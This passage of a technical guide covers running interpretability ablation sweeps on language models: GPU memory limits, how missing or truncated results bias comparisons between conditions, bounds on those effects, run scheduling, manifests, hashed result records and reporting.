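| Move saved tensors to the CPU | Saved tensors leave the GPU after each batch | Slower, and main memory can fill up |
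| Turn gradients off | Avoids at least 112 GiB of stored intermediate values | Rules out gradient-based analysis |
| Batches of 8 instead of 32 | The sum falls to 50 GiB | More passes, and some replies may change |
| 16-bit numbers instead of float32 | The sum falls to 55 GiB | Some replies may change |
| A new process for each condition | All memory is free again between conditions | The model has to load each time |

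Saving part of a tensor reduces memory only if the program copies that part. In PyTorch, `logits[:, -1]` is a view, which shares memory with the full tensor, so storing it keeps all 31.3 GiB. `logits[:, -1].clone()` takes 16 MiB and lets PyTorch free the full tensor. The `pos_slice` option in TransformerLens saves only chosen positions, and a team that uses it should check with `memory_allocated()` that the full activations have been freed.

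Cloning the last position's logits does not lower peak memory, because the model has already computed logits for every position by then. To lower the peak, the model has to skip computing the unwanted logits. *Reducing memory usage*, a change to Hugging Face's Transformers library, added the argument `num_logits_to_keep` (`logits_to_keep` in later versions) for this purpose and made text generation use it by default for Llama. A script that calls the model directly still gets logits for the whole prompt unless it sets the argument.

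Moving tensors to the CPU works best after selecting the part to keep. According to TransformerLens, caching directly to another device slows a run considerably, since every saved activation must leave the GPU during the forward pass. CPU memory can also run out. The list that added 38 GiB per condition would reach 229 GiB after all six conditions, so the program should write each batch to disk and then delete it from memory.

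Running each condition in a new process removes leaks, fragmentation and leftover hooks without requiring a diagnosis. It would let the sweep with the growing list finish, because each condition would end at 68 GiB and the next would start with no GPU memory allocated. But it doesn't help when a condition's own peak is too high, or when a leak grows fast enough to exhaust memory within one condition.

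Smaller batches and lower precision should come last because they can change the greedy replies, so they have to apply to every condition, including the baseline. The sweep budgeted above probably needs neither. With gradients off, no saved activations beyond the last position, and logits only where needed, the weights and KV cache take 46 GiB. That leaves ample room for temporary values, and the batch of 32 fits on the GPU in float32.

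## What missing results do to a comparison between conditions

A team that has cut its memory use can still run out of memory. The effect on the results depends on what the program does next:

| What the program does | What the results contain | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Earlier conditions in full, later ones not at all | A control that was due to run last is missing |
| Skips the failed batch and continues | Some conditions with fewer questions than others | The averages cover different questions |
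| Saves unfinished output as if it were complete | Replies that end mid-sentence, or a file with 150 of 200 replies | The analysis treats partial output as finished |
| Reruns the failed part with other settings | Every planned result | Conditions differ in batch size, precision or GPU as well as in the ablation |

A stopped run is the easiest outcome to notice. In the running example, the random direction is tested last. If the run stops before then, the team could report that removing the fitted direction changed the replies, but not that the change was specific to that direction. If only the fifth repeat of a condition is missing, the team loses nothing, because that repeat would have been a copy of the other four. The other three outcomes are harder to spot, since an average over 180 replies looks like an average over 200.

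### When the loss depends on the reply

Whether missing results bias a comparison depends on why they are missing. The standard classification, which grew out of the statistician Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s, has three categories. Results are missing completely at random if the chance of losing one is unrelated to the data, for example when another user's job fills the GPU's memory. They are missing at random if the chance depends only on things the team has recorded. For example, long prompts may fail more often, but if failure is unrelated to the reply among prompts of the same length, comparing prompts of similar length removes the bias. Results are missing not at random if the chance still depends on the lost result itself after accounting for everything the team recorded.

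Causes are easy to misclassify. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three classes, and lists safety refusals, slow connections and rate limits as causes of results missing completely at random. Rate limits may fit that description, but refusals probably don't, because whether a model refuses depends on the content of the question.

An ablation can cause results to go missing non-randomly. Suppose the team raises the limit on reply length from 150 to 2,000 tokens, and removing the fitted direction makes the model repeat itself. The longer replies exhaust the GPU's memory, and the exception handler skips those batches. The average then covers only the batches that finished, which contain the replies the ablation damaged least, and it excludes more replies as the ablation ruins more of them.

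One runaway reply also causes the results for the rest of its batch to be lost. With batches of 10, two failures remove 20 questions, as many as 18 of which might have had ordinary replies. This also makes the cause harder to establish. Losing 20 questions under the ablation and none in the baseline is weak evidence that the ablation is responsible, because there were only two failures. If failures were equally likely in both conditions, two of them would occur in the same condition half the time.

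No published ablation study seems to document this whole chain, but benchmarks show parts of it. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) asks models to infer a language's grammatical features from a sample of its sentences. In two versions of the task, increasing the sample from 128 to 1,024 sentence pairs raised the number of items that Qwen3.6 left unanswered from at most 29 to more than 190, out of 4,084. In nearly all of these cases, the output reached the 12,288-token limit, typically because the model was working through the sentences one by one. Dropping the unanswered items would hide most of the decline in accuracy. Accuracy on the answered items fell only from 79.2% to 78.4% in one version and 77.0% in the other, but it falls to about 75% and 73% if unanswered items count as wrong, as they do in the paper's main results.

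Missing results can bias a comparison in either direction. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how models respond to requests that would shift power, and cuts off responses at 5,000 tokens because a few degenerate into repetition. In English, models refused in 59% of the truncated responses and 14% of the others, although only 17 English responses were truncated. The gap was similar in Swahili (56% against 17%), but in Chinese the refusal rate was slightly lower among truncated responses (10% against 14%). Two models produced 843 of the 989 truncated Swahili responses, and the study leaves both out of its language comparisons. That lowers the truncated share in Swahili from 5.37% to 0.86%, but the comparisons then cover fewer models.

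A low overall rate of loss can also hide a high rate in one condition. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) excludes 60 of 2,376 records (2.5%) because of pipeline faults. But one of its 12 models lost 28 of at most 198 records (about 14%), while five models lost none.

### Failures that are results

If an ablation makes a model repeat itself until memory runs out, the team should count the repetition as an effect of the ablation. A reply lost because another program filled the GPU is not evidence about the ablation. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, makes this distinction. It had no scorable result for 38 of 7,952 combinations of model and question. Six of these were replies that its software could not parse, and the benchmark reports them as real model behaviour instead of retrying until it gets a usable reply. Four more came from provider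 timeouts and a rate-limit rejection, and the other 28 came from a question with an outdated rule.

An ablation sweep could use "did not finish" as a separate verdict alongside "kept the answer" and "abandoned it", but researchers can assign it only if the program recorded what happened. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, lists its missing outputs question by question, which most studies don't do. Even so, one model returned 22 blank answers for which no reason was recorded, so nobody can tell whether the model caused them.

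Partial replies are risky because a grader will usually give them a verdict anyway. A reply cut off after "You're right, I apologise. Let me check" might have ended with the original answer or a new one. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) estimates how much truncation could matter by multiplying the share of truncated replies (r) by the difference in pass rate between truncated and other replies (Δ). The product was below 0.04 for all but one combination of model and test. The exception, at 0.10, came from a model that fell into loops of stacked accent marks.

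The product r × Δ is the amount by which the pass rate would change if the truncated replies were dropped. The paper calls it a worst-case bound, but it doesn't allow for wrong verdicts on those replies. Suppose 10% of replies are truncated and the grader passes half of the truncated replies and half of the others. Then Δ is zero and so is the product, but the true pass rate could be 5 points higher or lower.

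### Bounds for the running example

Suppose the baseline run finishes all 200 questions and the model abandons its answer on 40 of them (20%). With the fitted direction removed, two batches of 10 fail, and the model abandons its answer on 27 of the remaining 180 (15%). The apparent change is −5 percentage points, the same as in the complete sweep.

The 20 missing replies could have gone either way:

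| Missing replies | Abandoned under ablation | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All keep the answer | 27 of 200 (13.5%) | −6.5 points |
| Same rate as the rest | 30 of 200 (15%) | −5 points |
| All abandon it | 47 of 200 (23.5%) | +3.5 points |

The data therefore don't show whether the ablation makes the model give way more or less often. Bounds of this kind, usually associated with the economist Charles Manski, require no assumption about why results are missing. If the outcome is yes-or-no and only one condition has missing results, the distance between the bounds equals the share missing from that condition, here 10 percentage points. If both conditions have missing results, the distance is the sum of the two shares. At these rates, losing about 12 of the 200 ablated replies would be enough to leave the direction of the effect uncertain.

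The effect disappears if the model abandoned its answer on 13 of the 20 missing questions, a rate of 65% compared with 15% on the questions that finished. Such a difference would be very surprising if another user's job caused the failures, but it is quite possible if repetition caused them, because a reply that keeps repeating "You're right" counts as abandonment. A reply that keeps repeating "Mars" doesn't, so the text generated before the failure could narrow the bounds considerably.

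*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) applies such bounds to a study of whether AI housing recommendations change with cues about the user's identity. The study lost 209 of 6,840 calls, and in one model the loss rate varied with the cue, from 3.26% with one name to 4.74% with no name. For every comparison, the study filled in the missing values twice, first with the extreme that would most enlarge the difference and then with the one that would most reduce it. The bounds were tight because only about 3% of the results were missing. One rate of 39.0% could have been anywhere from 37.8% to 41.0%. The differences in rent between identity cues stayed within about $140 of zero, which is small compared with the study's main effect of $700.

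These bounds account only for the missing replies. The 200 questions are still a sample, and adding the usual 95% margin at each end widens the range in the running example to roughly −12 to +10 points. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares how well models predict people's survey answers from different kinds of information. Its bounds let the error on each missing prediction take any value from 0 to 1. They excluded zero in 256 of 270 comparisons, but in only 102 once they were widened to allow for the sampling of people.

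### Comparing only the questions that finished

Comparing 40 of 200 with 27 of 180 mixes two different sets of questions. A common remedy is to use only the 180 questions that finished in both conditions. The baseline is complete, so the team can look up how the intact model did on the 20 lost questions:

| Baseline on the 20 lost questions | Baseline on the other 180 | Ablation on the same 180 | Change |
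|---|---|---|---|
| 4 abandoned | 36 (20%) | 27 (15%) | −5.0 points |
| 10 abandoned | 30 (16.7%) | 27 (15%) | −1.7 points |

In the second case, two thirds of the apparent effect came from losing questions on which the model gives way easily. Restricting the comparison to questions with results in both conditions removes that error and allows the paired analysis. If the results are missing completely at random, no further correction is needed.

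Restricting the comparison to 180 questions cannot recover the ablation's effect on the 20 lost ones. The bounds for all 200 are −6.5 to +3.5 in both rows, because the lost replies are still unknown. The ablation also partly determined which 180 questions remained, since they are the ones the ablated model could complete. The result applies to questions like these and may be too favourable for the rest.

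Aamir and Bin Adil similarly restrict their data, though not because of memory, by keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly in both arms. This removes any question on which the ablation destroyed the model's knowledge, so the 4.8-point reduction in Qwen2.5-7B applies only to questions the model still answered correctly after the ablation. Reporting how many questions each arm lost would show how much this selection could affect the result.

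### Reruns on another GPU

Rerunning the failed part fills the gap but can introduce a difference in settings. For example, in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) tried to reproduce a published method for adapting models that detect seizures in EEG recordings. One experiment compared training only the model's last block, its last two blocks, or all of them. The first two versions ran on an A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory. Training all the blocks ran out of memory there, so they reran that version unchanged on an L40S with 48 GB.

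At the end of training, the three versions scored 88.6, 88.4 and 87.9 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The version on the larger GPU scored up to 0.7 points lower than the others. The difference could come from the number of blocks, the GPU or neither, because rerunning the published code with the same seed had already changed a score by 0.71. Johny and Sankoorikal state that they can't separate a GPU effect. They also report that the rerun overwrote the log of the failed attempt.

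The mixture of GPUs probably did little harm in that experiment, since the aim was only to check whether each score came within 2 points of the published one. Detecting a small difference between the versions would have required running at least one of the smaller ones on the L40S too, with several seeds. Nine other jobs ran out of the host computer's main memory instead. Johny and Sankoorikal moved those to a larger machine with the same type of GPU, which avoided the problem.

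In the running example, an imperfect rerun is still much better than leaving out the 20 lost replies. If the team reran those questions in half precision and one label in ten changed, as Aamir and Bin Adil found, about two labels would differ. That is 1 percentage point, compared with 10 points of uncertainty from the missing replies. Running the baseline on the same 20 questions in half precision too would keep the settings the same within each pair.

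### Trials and conditions that never finished

Failures can remove whole runs as well as single replies. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained small language models to find the right path through a star-shaped graph. Each experiment had five trials with different seeds, except for a few in which some trials "prematurely stopped" because of problems with the GPU cluster. Frydenlund does not attribute these problems to memory exhaustion. The main measure is the share of trials that learned the task, so losing one trial can change the result. If three of four finished trials succeed, the rate is 75%, but the fifth would have made it either 60% or 80%.

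The loss may not have been random, either. A trial took up to about a day if the model never learned the task, and less if it did. Unsuccessful trials therefore ran longer and were more exposed to cluster failures, which would make the success rates slightly too high. With 1,220 trials and only a few experiments affected, this can hardly change the paper's main conclusions.

Neither study measures how common such losses are in interpretability research, and there seems to be no published estimate. The closest interpretability case is *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), which copies activations between runs of a model to study how it follows instructions. One model's scores on an object-counting task are missing "due to a model error", which could mean a memory failure or something unrelated.

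Researchers also leave out conditions deliberately because they lack time, money or hardware, and the same questions apply. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) dropped one part of a planning test because it needed too many resources, especially for the larger models. Sixty per cent of the prompts in that part were longer than 14,000 words, so the missing results were related to prompt length, and the remaining scores can't show how the models plan with very long inputs.

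Missing results distort a comparison more when the results seen so far influence the decision to stop. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) looks for the components that a formula-finding model uses for each mathematical operation. For most operations, it replaced activations both with averages and with values from other inputs. For powers and exponentials it used only averages, partly because computing time was limited and partly because that method had already found correct sets of components. The paper discloses this, but disagreement between the two methods would have been most informative where the first had succeeded.

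Aamir and Bin Adil's missing ablation is a better example of stopping early. Before collecting data, they committed to ablating the direction in any model where it passed a validation test, and to stopping when spending reached a limit. The test measured how well the direction separated replies that gave way from replies that held firm, with 0.5 for chance and 0.70 as the pass mark. Qwen2.5-14B passed with 0.720, but spending reached the limit, so they deferred the ablation. They had not seen its result, so it can't have influenced the decision.

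The gap still matters for one of their conclusions. They argue that the further a direction clears the pass mark, the more its removal changes behaviour. This rests on three models:

| Model | Validation score | Change in switching rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1, not significant |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | Not run |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 |

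On this pattern they predict no effect in the 14B model. The prediction is useful but untested, and a clear effect at 0.720 would count against the pattern. The missing model is the largest of the eight because larger models need more resources to run. Float32 had already limited the study to models of up to about 14 billion parameters on a single GPU. Without the 14B result, the causal evidence stops at 8 billion parameters, although the behavioural results extend to 14 billion.

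## How to order, record and report a sweep

Like Aamir and Bin Adil, who fixed their spending limit before collecting data, the team in the running example can decide in advance what the sweep contains, which order it follows and what happens when part of it fails. The plan below keeps the budget of 6,000 generations but spends only a tenth of it on repeats:

| Use | Generations |
|---|---|
| 600 questions in nine conditions | 5,400 |
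| A second run of 60 of those questions in every condition | 540 |
| A last baseline run on 60 questions | 60 |

The nine conditions are the baseline, the three head ablations, the fitted direction and four random directions instead of one. Each question gets one of five wordings of the user's objection. Four hundred of the questions are new. If Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly at the same rate as in the capitulation study, the team would have to screen about 660 questions to find them.

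### The manifest

The manifest has one row for every planned result, with the question, wording, condition and block. A block is a group of questions that always run together as one batch. Blocks of 30 divide 600 questions evenly, so no batch is short. The team can put prompts of similar length in the same block to reduce padding, but it should then shuffle the order of the blocks. Otherwise a run that stops early will have covered only the short prompts.

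The manifest also records the limit on reply length, the main comparisons, the rule for memory failures, the ten chosen heads, the ten random ones and the file that holds each direction. Saving the directions is safer than saving a seed, because a later version of the program might use the random numbers in a different order.

A hash of the manifest shows whether anyone has changed it since the hash was computed. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any length into a 64-character string, and even a one-letter change gives a different string. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), a study of how models revise text after feedback, lists the location, row count and SHA-256 hash of every file its analysis reads. Few long runs go exactly as planned, so a list of departures from the plan is also important. Aamir and Bin Adil published their hypotheses, models and order of execution before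 the run, and their paper lists six departures.

### Rehearsal and one repeat

The rehearsal runs the 30 longest prompts as one batch, under the condition that needs the most memory. The program ignores the end-of-reply marker, so every reply reaches the 150-token limit. Running the batch three times gives the peak memory and the time per batch, and shows whether memory grows from one run to the next.

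The team then runs two blocks twice in all nine conditions, keeping the first pass as results and using the second only to test repeatability. The second pass should use a new process and run the blocks in reverse order, because Prejzner's check on a single task missed mismatches that may have depended on a prompt's place in the run. If all 540 pairs match, the true mismatch rate is probably below about 0.6%, although replies from the same batch are not fully independent.

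Exact agreement between runs is a realistic target. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), which tests compressed models from public collections, reproduced all 225 answers byte for byte on a second machine with the same type of GPU, software build and task order. Agreement can be much worse when the batches vary. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), greedy reruns reproduced only 12 to 58% of responses exactly and changed 1.0 to 4.3% of the verdicts on whether the model had refused, which the paper attributes to the composition of the batches. The changed verdicts nearly cancelled out, so the headline gaps moved by at most 0.010. A team that finds mismatches despite fixed blocks should first look for the cause and, if it can't remove the cause, report how many texts and how many labels changed.

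### Two schedules

The program can finish one condition on all 20 blocks before it starts the next, or run each block through all nine conditions. The table shows what each schedule leaves behind if the run stops after 60% of its 180 batches:

| | One condition at a time | All conditions for each block |
|---|---|---|
| Hook installations | 8 | 160 |
| Results so far | Five full conditions and 40% of a sixth | 360 questions in all nine conditions |
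| What is missing | Most of one condition and all of three others | 240 questions in every condition |
| Where gradual changes fall | On the late conditions | On the late questions, in every condition |

Finishing one condition at a time keeps the code simple, but if the sweep stops early, the missing conditions may be the controls. With the other schedule, the team can still make every planned comparison, though less precisely. The variance from the earlier calculation gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the fitted direction, instead of 1.7.

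More installations mean more chances to leave a hook behind, so the program can rerun the short restoration test before each batch. This adds five passes to the 150 in a full-length batch, or about 3%. Prefix caching has to stay off throughout.

In all eight of their main comparisons, Son and colleagues ran the arm with memory before the arm without it. Their system gave up on one question with memory and 20 without. Because the order never varied, they can't tell whether the memory setting, the order or the time of day caused the difference. In a ninth comparison, an outage hit the last 17 questions of the second arm. Memory appeared to add 7.1 percentage points when they scored failed questions as wrong, but the difference was −0.6 points when they excluded those questions. Including that comparison in the overall estimate would have given an interval from +0.1 to +6.5 points, so the outage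 would have made memory's benefit look statistically significant. They had left the comparison out because its questions overlapped with those in three of the others.

Memory leaks, software updates and a replaced GPU can affect late batches more than early ones, although time alone does not change a greedy reply on the team's own machine. The grader can also drift if it is a model on a company's server. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) notes that a provider can change the model behind a fixed name. The grader should therefore receive all nine replies to a question close together, in random order and without condition names.

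Cycling through the conditions is the better schedule for this sweep. The manifest should give each block its own random order of conditions, so that the baseline does not always come first and no condition always follows the same one. If the team has two GPUs, each should run ten blocks in all nine conditions. Any difference between the GPUs then affects both conditions in every paired comparison.

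### A policy for memory failures

The rule for memory failures has to exist before the team sees any results, or the results could influence which failures it repairs. A suitable rule for this sweep has three steps:

1. The program logs the error and exits, and a new process runs the failed batch once more with the same settings. This is enough if the cause was a leak or another user's job.
2. If the batch fails again, the program reruns the whole block in all nine conditions, in batches of 15. The earlier replies from that block stay on file but do not enter the analysis.
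3. If a batch of 15 fails, the block counts as missing in every condition, and the report gives the reason.

A reply that reaches the length limit is a result, so the program does not retry it.

Rerunning only the failed batch in two halves would take less compute, but its batch size would then differ from the baseline's, which can change the generated text. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* compared a trial in batches of four with runs of one case at a time, and the text differed on seven of eight test cases. The trial was stopped and excluded. A version with a batch size of one matched on every case.

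### The result record

Each reply gets a record, which the program adds to the end of a file and never edits:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question, wording, condition | q0417, wording 3, fitted direction |
| Attempt | 1 |
| Prompt hash and output hash | 5e1c…, a90b… |
| Hash of the direction or list of heads | 77d2… |
| Calls per hook, and passes | 150, 150 |
| Prompt tokens and reply tokens | 96, 64 |
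| Stop reason | End of reply |
| Engine and version | TransformerLens, with its exact version |
| Precision | float32 |
| Batch layout | Block 12, size 30, position 7, padding 4 |
| GPU and driver | Model, device number and driver version |
| Start and finish times | 14:02:11, 14:03:58 |
| Status | Complete |

The full text of the prompt and reply goes in the same file. In this example the reply has 64 tokens but the hooks ran 150 times, because the batch continued until its longest reply finished.

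The batch layout needs its own field because batch size alone doesn't predict which replies change. In Verma's first trial, the reply changed in a batch of eight copies of the prompt but not in batches of 32 or 128. The stop reason shows which replies reached the limit. *Broken on Arrival* also gives each output a repetition score, which is six times the count of the output's most common six-word sequence, divided by the output's total number of words. A score like this would detect the loops that affected Llama-3.1-8B without anyone having to read every reply.

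Other projects save parts of this record. *CroissantMiner* (2026), which extracts dataset descriptions from papers, attaches the model version, a shortened prompt hash, the running time, the token counts and the version of its PDF reader to every output. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* marks the fields it could not fill, such as driver versions and hashes of the model's weights. An entry marked "missing" is more useful than a blank, which could also mean the field did not apply.

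### Failures, restarts and the last baseline

The program should write a "started" record before each batch and save all 30 replies together when the batch finishes, so that a crash leaves a "started" record with no saved replies. Similarly, Wong's software, which supervises AI agents as they adjust machine learning programs, creates a marker file before each trial. It won't begin another trial until the first has a final record, even if the first crashed.

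Wong also ran 50 trials with a version that logged only successes, and 43 of them left no record. That number depends on the two tasks, which were chosen for their different failure rates. The more general problem is that when every trial in one task failed, the log was empty, as if nobody had run the task.

After a restart, the program compares the manifest with the records and runs every incomplete batch in full, because running only the unsaved questions would change the batch size. Before analysis, a check confirms that each combination of question, wording and condition has exactly one accepted record. The analysis should match conditions by question rather than by row number, since one missing row would pair every later question with the wrong partner. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) publishes a receipt for each sample that records its completion time and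 whether it was valid on the first pass. It also includes a field for whether any sample needed a second attempt.

A restarted process may also differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 intermediate states of tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from each state agreed with each other in all 24 cases. They differed from the original run in nine cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the current position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference.

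A resumed sweep should load its reference logits from disk. If it computes new ones, its restoration test only compares the new process with itself.

After the main sweep, the program reruns the baseline on two blocks, one from early in the run and one from late, and compares the output hashes with the originals. It should stop launching new blocks early enough to leave time for this check.

### Reading the hashes

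Comparing hashes shows quickly which replies are identical:

| Replies compared | Expected | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Same question and condition, run twice | All identical | Any difference |
| An ablation and the baseline | Some identical | All identical, so the hook may not have acted |
| Two different ablations | Some identical | All identical, so a leftover hook may be in control |
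| Different questions, same condition | Few identical | Many identical, so the model may be repeating a stock phrase |

Prompt hashes must match across the conditions of a question and differ between questions. The team should count distinct results by combination of question, wording and condition, treating matching repeats as one. Counting distinct texts would undercount them, because two questions can independently get the same reply, such as "You're right, I apologise."

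Hashes can also confirm that every condition starts from the same state. Wong's software hashes the files that an agent may edit before each trial. In one experiment, the starting hashes of the 15 runs did not all match because the program had failed to restore the original file. Wong reran all 15, but the rerun scripts deleted the old records and reused their names, so readers can't inspect the faulty runs. An ablation sweep can save a hash of the test prompts' logits before every batch, and all 180 hashes should match.

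### The report

Suppose the reserved GPU time ends after 19 of the 20 blocks. With invented results, the table could look like this:

| Condition | Completed / planned | Same text as baseline | Abandoned | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 570 / 600 | – | 114 | – |
| Chosen heads, zero | 570 / 600 | 71 | 68 | −8.1 (−11.0 to −5.1) |
| Chosen heads, mean | 570 / 600 | 88 | 80 | −6.0 (−8.9 to −3.0) |
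| Random heads, zero | 570 / 600 | 119 | 111 | −0.5 (−3.2 to +2.2) |
| Fitted direction | 570 / 600 | 96 | 86 | −4.9 (−8.3 to −1.5) |
| Four random directions | 2,280 / 2,400 | 80 to 103 each | 112 to 117 each | −0.4 to +0.5 (range of the four) |

A short methods paragraph supplies the rest:

> We planned 5,400 replies, from 600 questions in nine conditions, and completed 5,130, one for each of 570 questions in each condition. The last block of 30 questions is missing from every condition because our GPU time ran out. We used greedy decoding. To test repeatability, we generated 600 more replies, which matched the originals exactly and are not in the analysis. The unit of analysis is the question (n = 570). We assigned one of five wordings to each question and drew four random directions; the other ablations were fixed. The intervals are paired and unadjusted for multiple comparisons, and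 they do not cover other wordings or models. One block ran out of memory twice. We reran it in all nine conditions in batches of 15 and excluded the 90 replies it had already produced.

By contrast, "mean of five runs, standard deviation 0" leaves out the number of questions, whether any results are missing and whether anything differed between the runs. Readers may also mistake the zero, which is a property of greedy decoding, for a sign of very precise measurement. Shepard avoids this misunderstanding by stating that "replication" means new items, not reruns. *There Is No Neutral Harness* reports that two more models were prepared but are missing because they hung while the inference engine was starting, and that these failures are not evidence about the models' answers.

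### Reporting proposals from 2026

In 2026, several groups proposed standard records for AI experiments, mostly for benchmark scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines a common file format for results from any source. Each run gets its own identifier, so repeated or conflicting runs stay visible, and an optional second file holds the individual prompts and outputs. The format accepts incomplete records because a stricter one would exclude most existing results.

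In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used such records to examine about 102,000 published results. At least one basic field needed for reproduction was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Their check covers settings such as temperature and maximum reply length, so an ablation could pass without evidence that its hooks ran. They also leave decisions made before a run to preregistration, which is where the manifest belongs.

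*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) is closer to what an ablation study needs. It asks researchers to report the intervention type and settings, thresholds, data and code in a structured form, so that an auditor can recompute the statistics. It would also be useful to report the number of hook calls and any planned results that are missing. Software such as *MURANO* (2026), which builds interpretability experiments from reusable steps with a shared store of results, would be a good place to record both automatically.

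The team could publish its scores in the common format and put its own records in the file of individual outputs. It would gain nothing by waiting for a standard that covers hooks.

### What the safeguards cost

If the GPU produces 1,000 replies an hour, the 6,000 generations take six hours. The costs are roughly these:

| Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|
| Manifest, records and hashes | Perhaps a day of programming, and about 10 MB of storage |
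| Rehearsal | 5 minutes |
| Second run of two blocks in every condition | 32 minutes |
| Restoration test before each batch | 11 minutes |
| Last baseline run | 4 minutes |
| Rerunning one block after a memory failure | At least 16 minutes |
| Screening 660 more questions | Up to 40 minutes, plus grading |

For a small laboratory, the programming is the largest item, but later sweeps can reuse the code. Hashes also save money on grading, since identical replies to the same question need only one verdict. In the original plan of five greedy repeats, grading each distinct reply once would have cut 6,000 paid verdicts to 1,200. If GPU time is very short, the team can run the repeatability test on one block instead of two.

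Aamir and Bin Adil, who describe themselves as independent researchers, published a plan, logged their departures from it and provided one command that regenerates every results table, but using float32 limited the size of the models they could run. A laboratory that can't run its models in float32 can run every condition in the same 16-bit format and measure how many labels change when the batch size does.

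Some of the money may be better spent on checking the grader. One of the two authors graded 200 replies by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts, and the hand grades matched those verdicts on only 81% of replies. The disagreement rate ranged from 12% for appeals to authority to 31% for plain doubt, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Grading 200 replies takes a person a few hours and needs no GPU. A grader that errs on nearly one reply in five is a larger source of error than most of the numerical effects that the other safeguards control.
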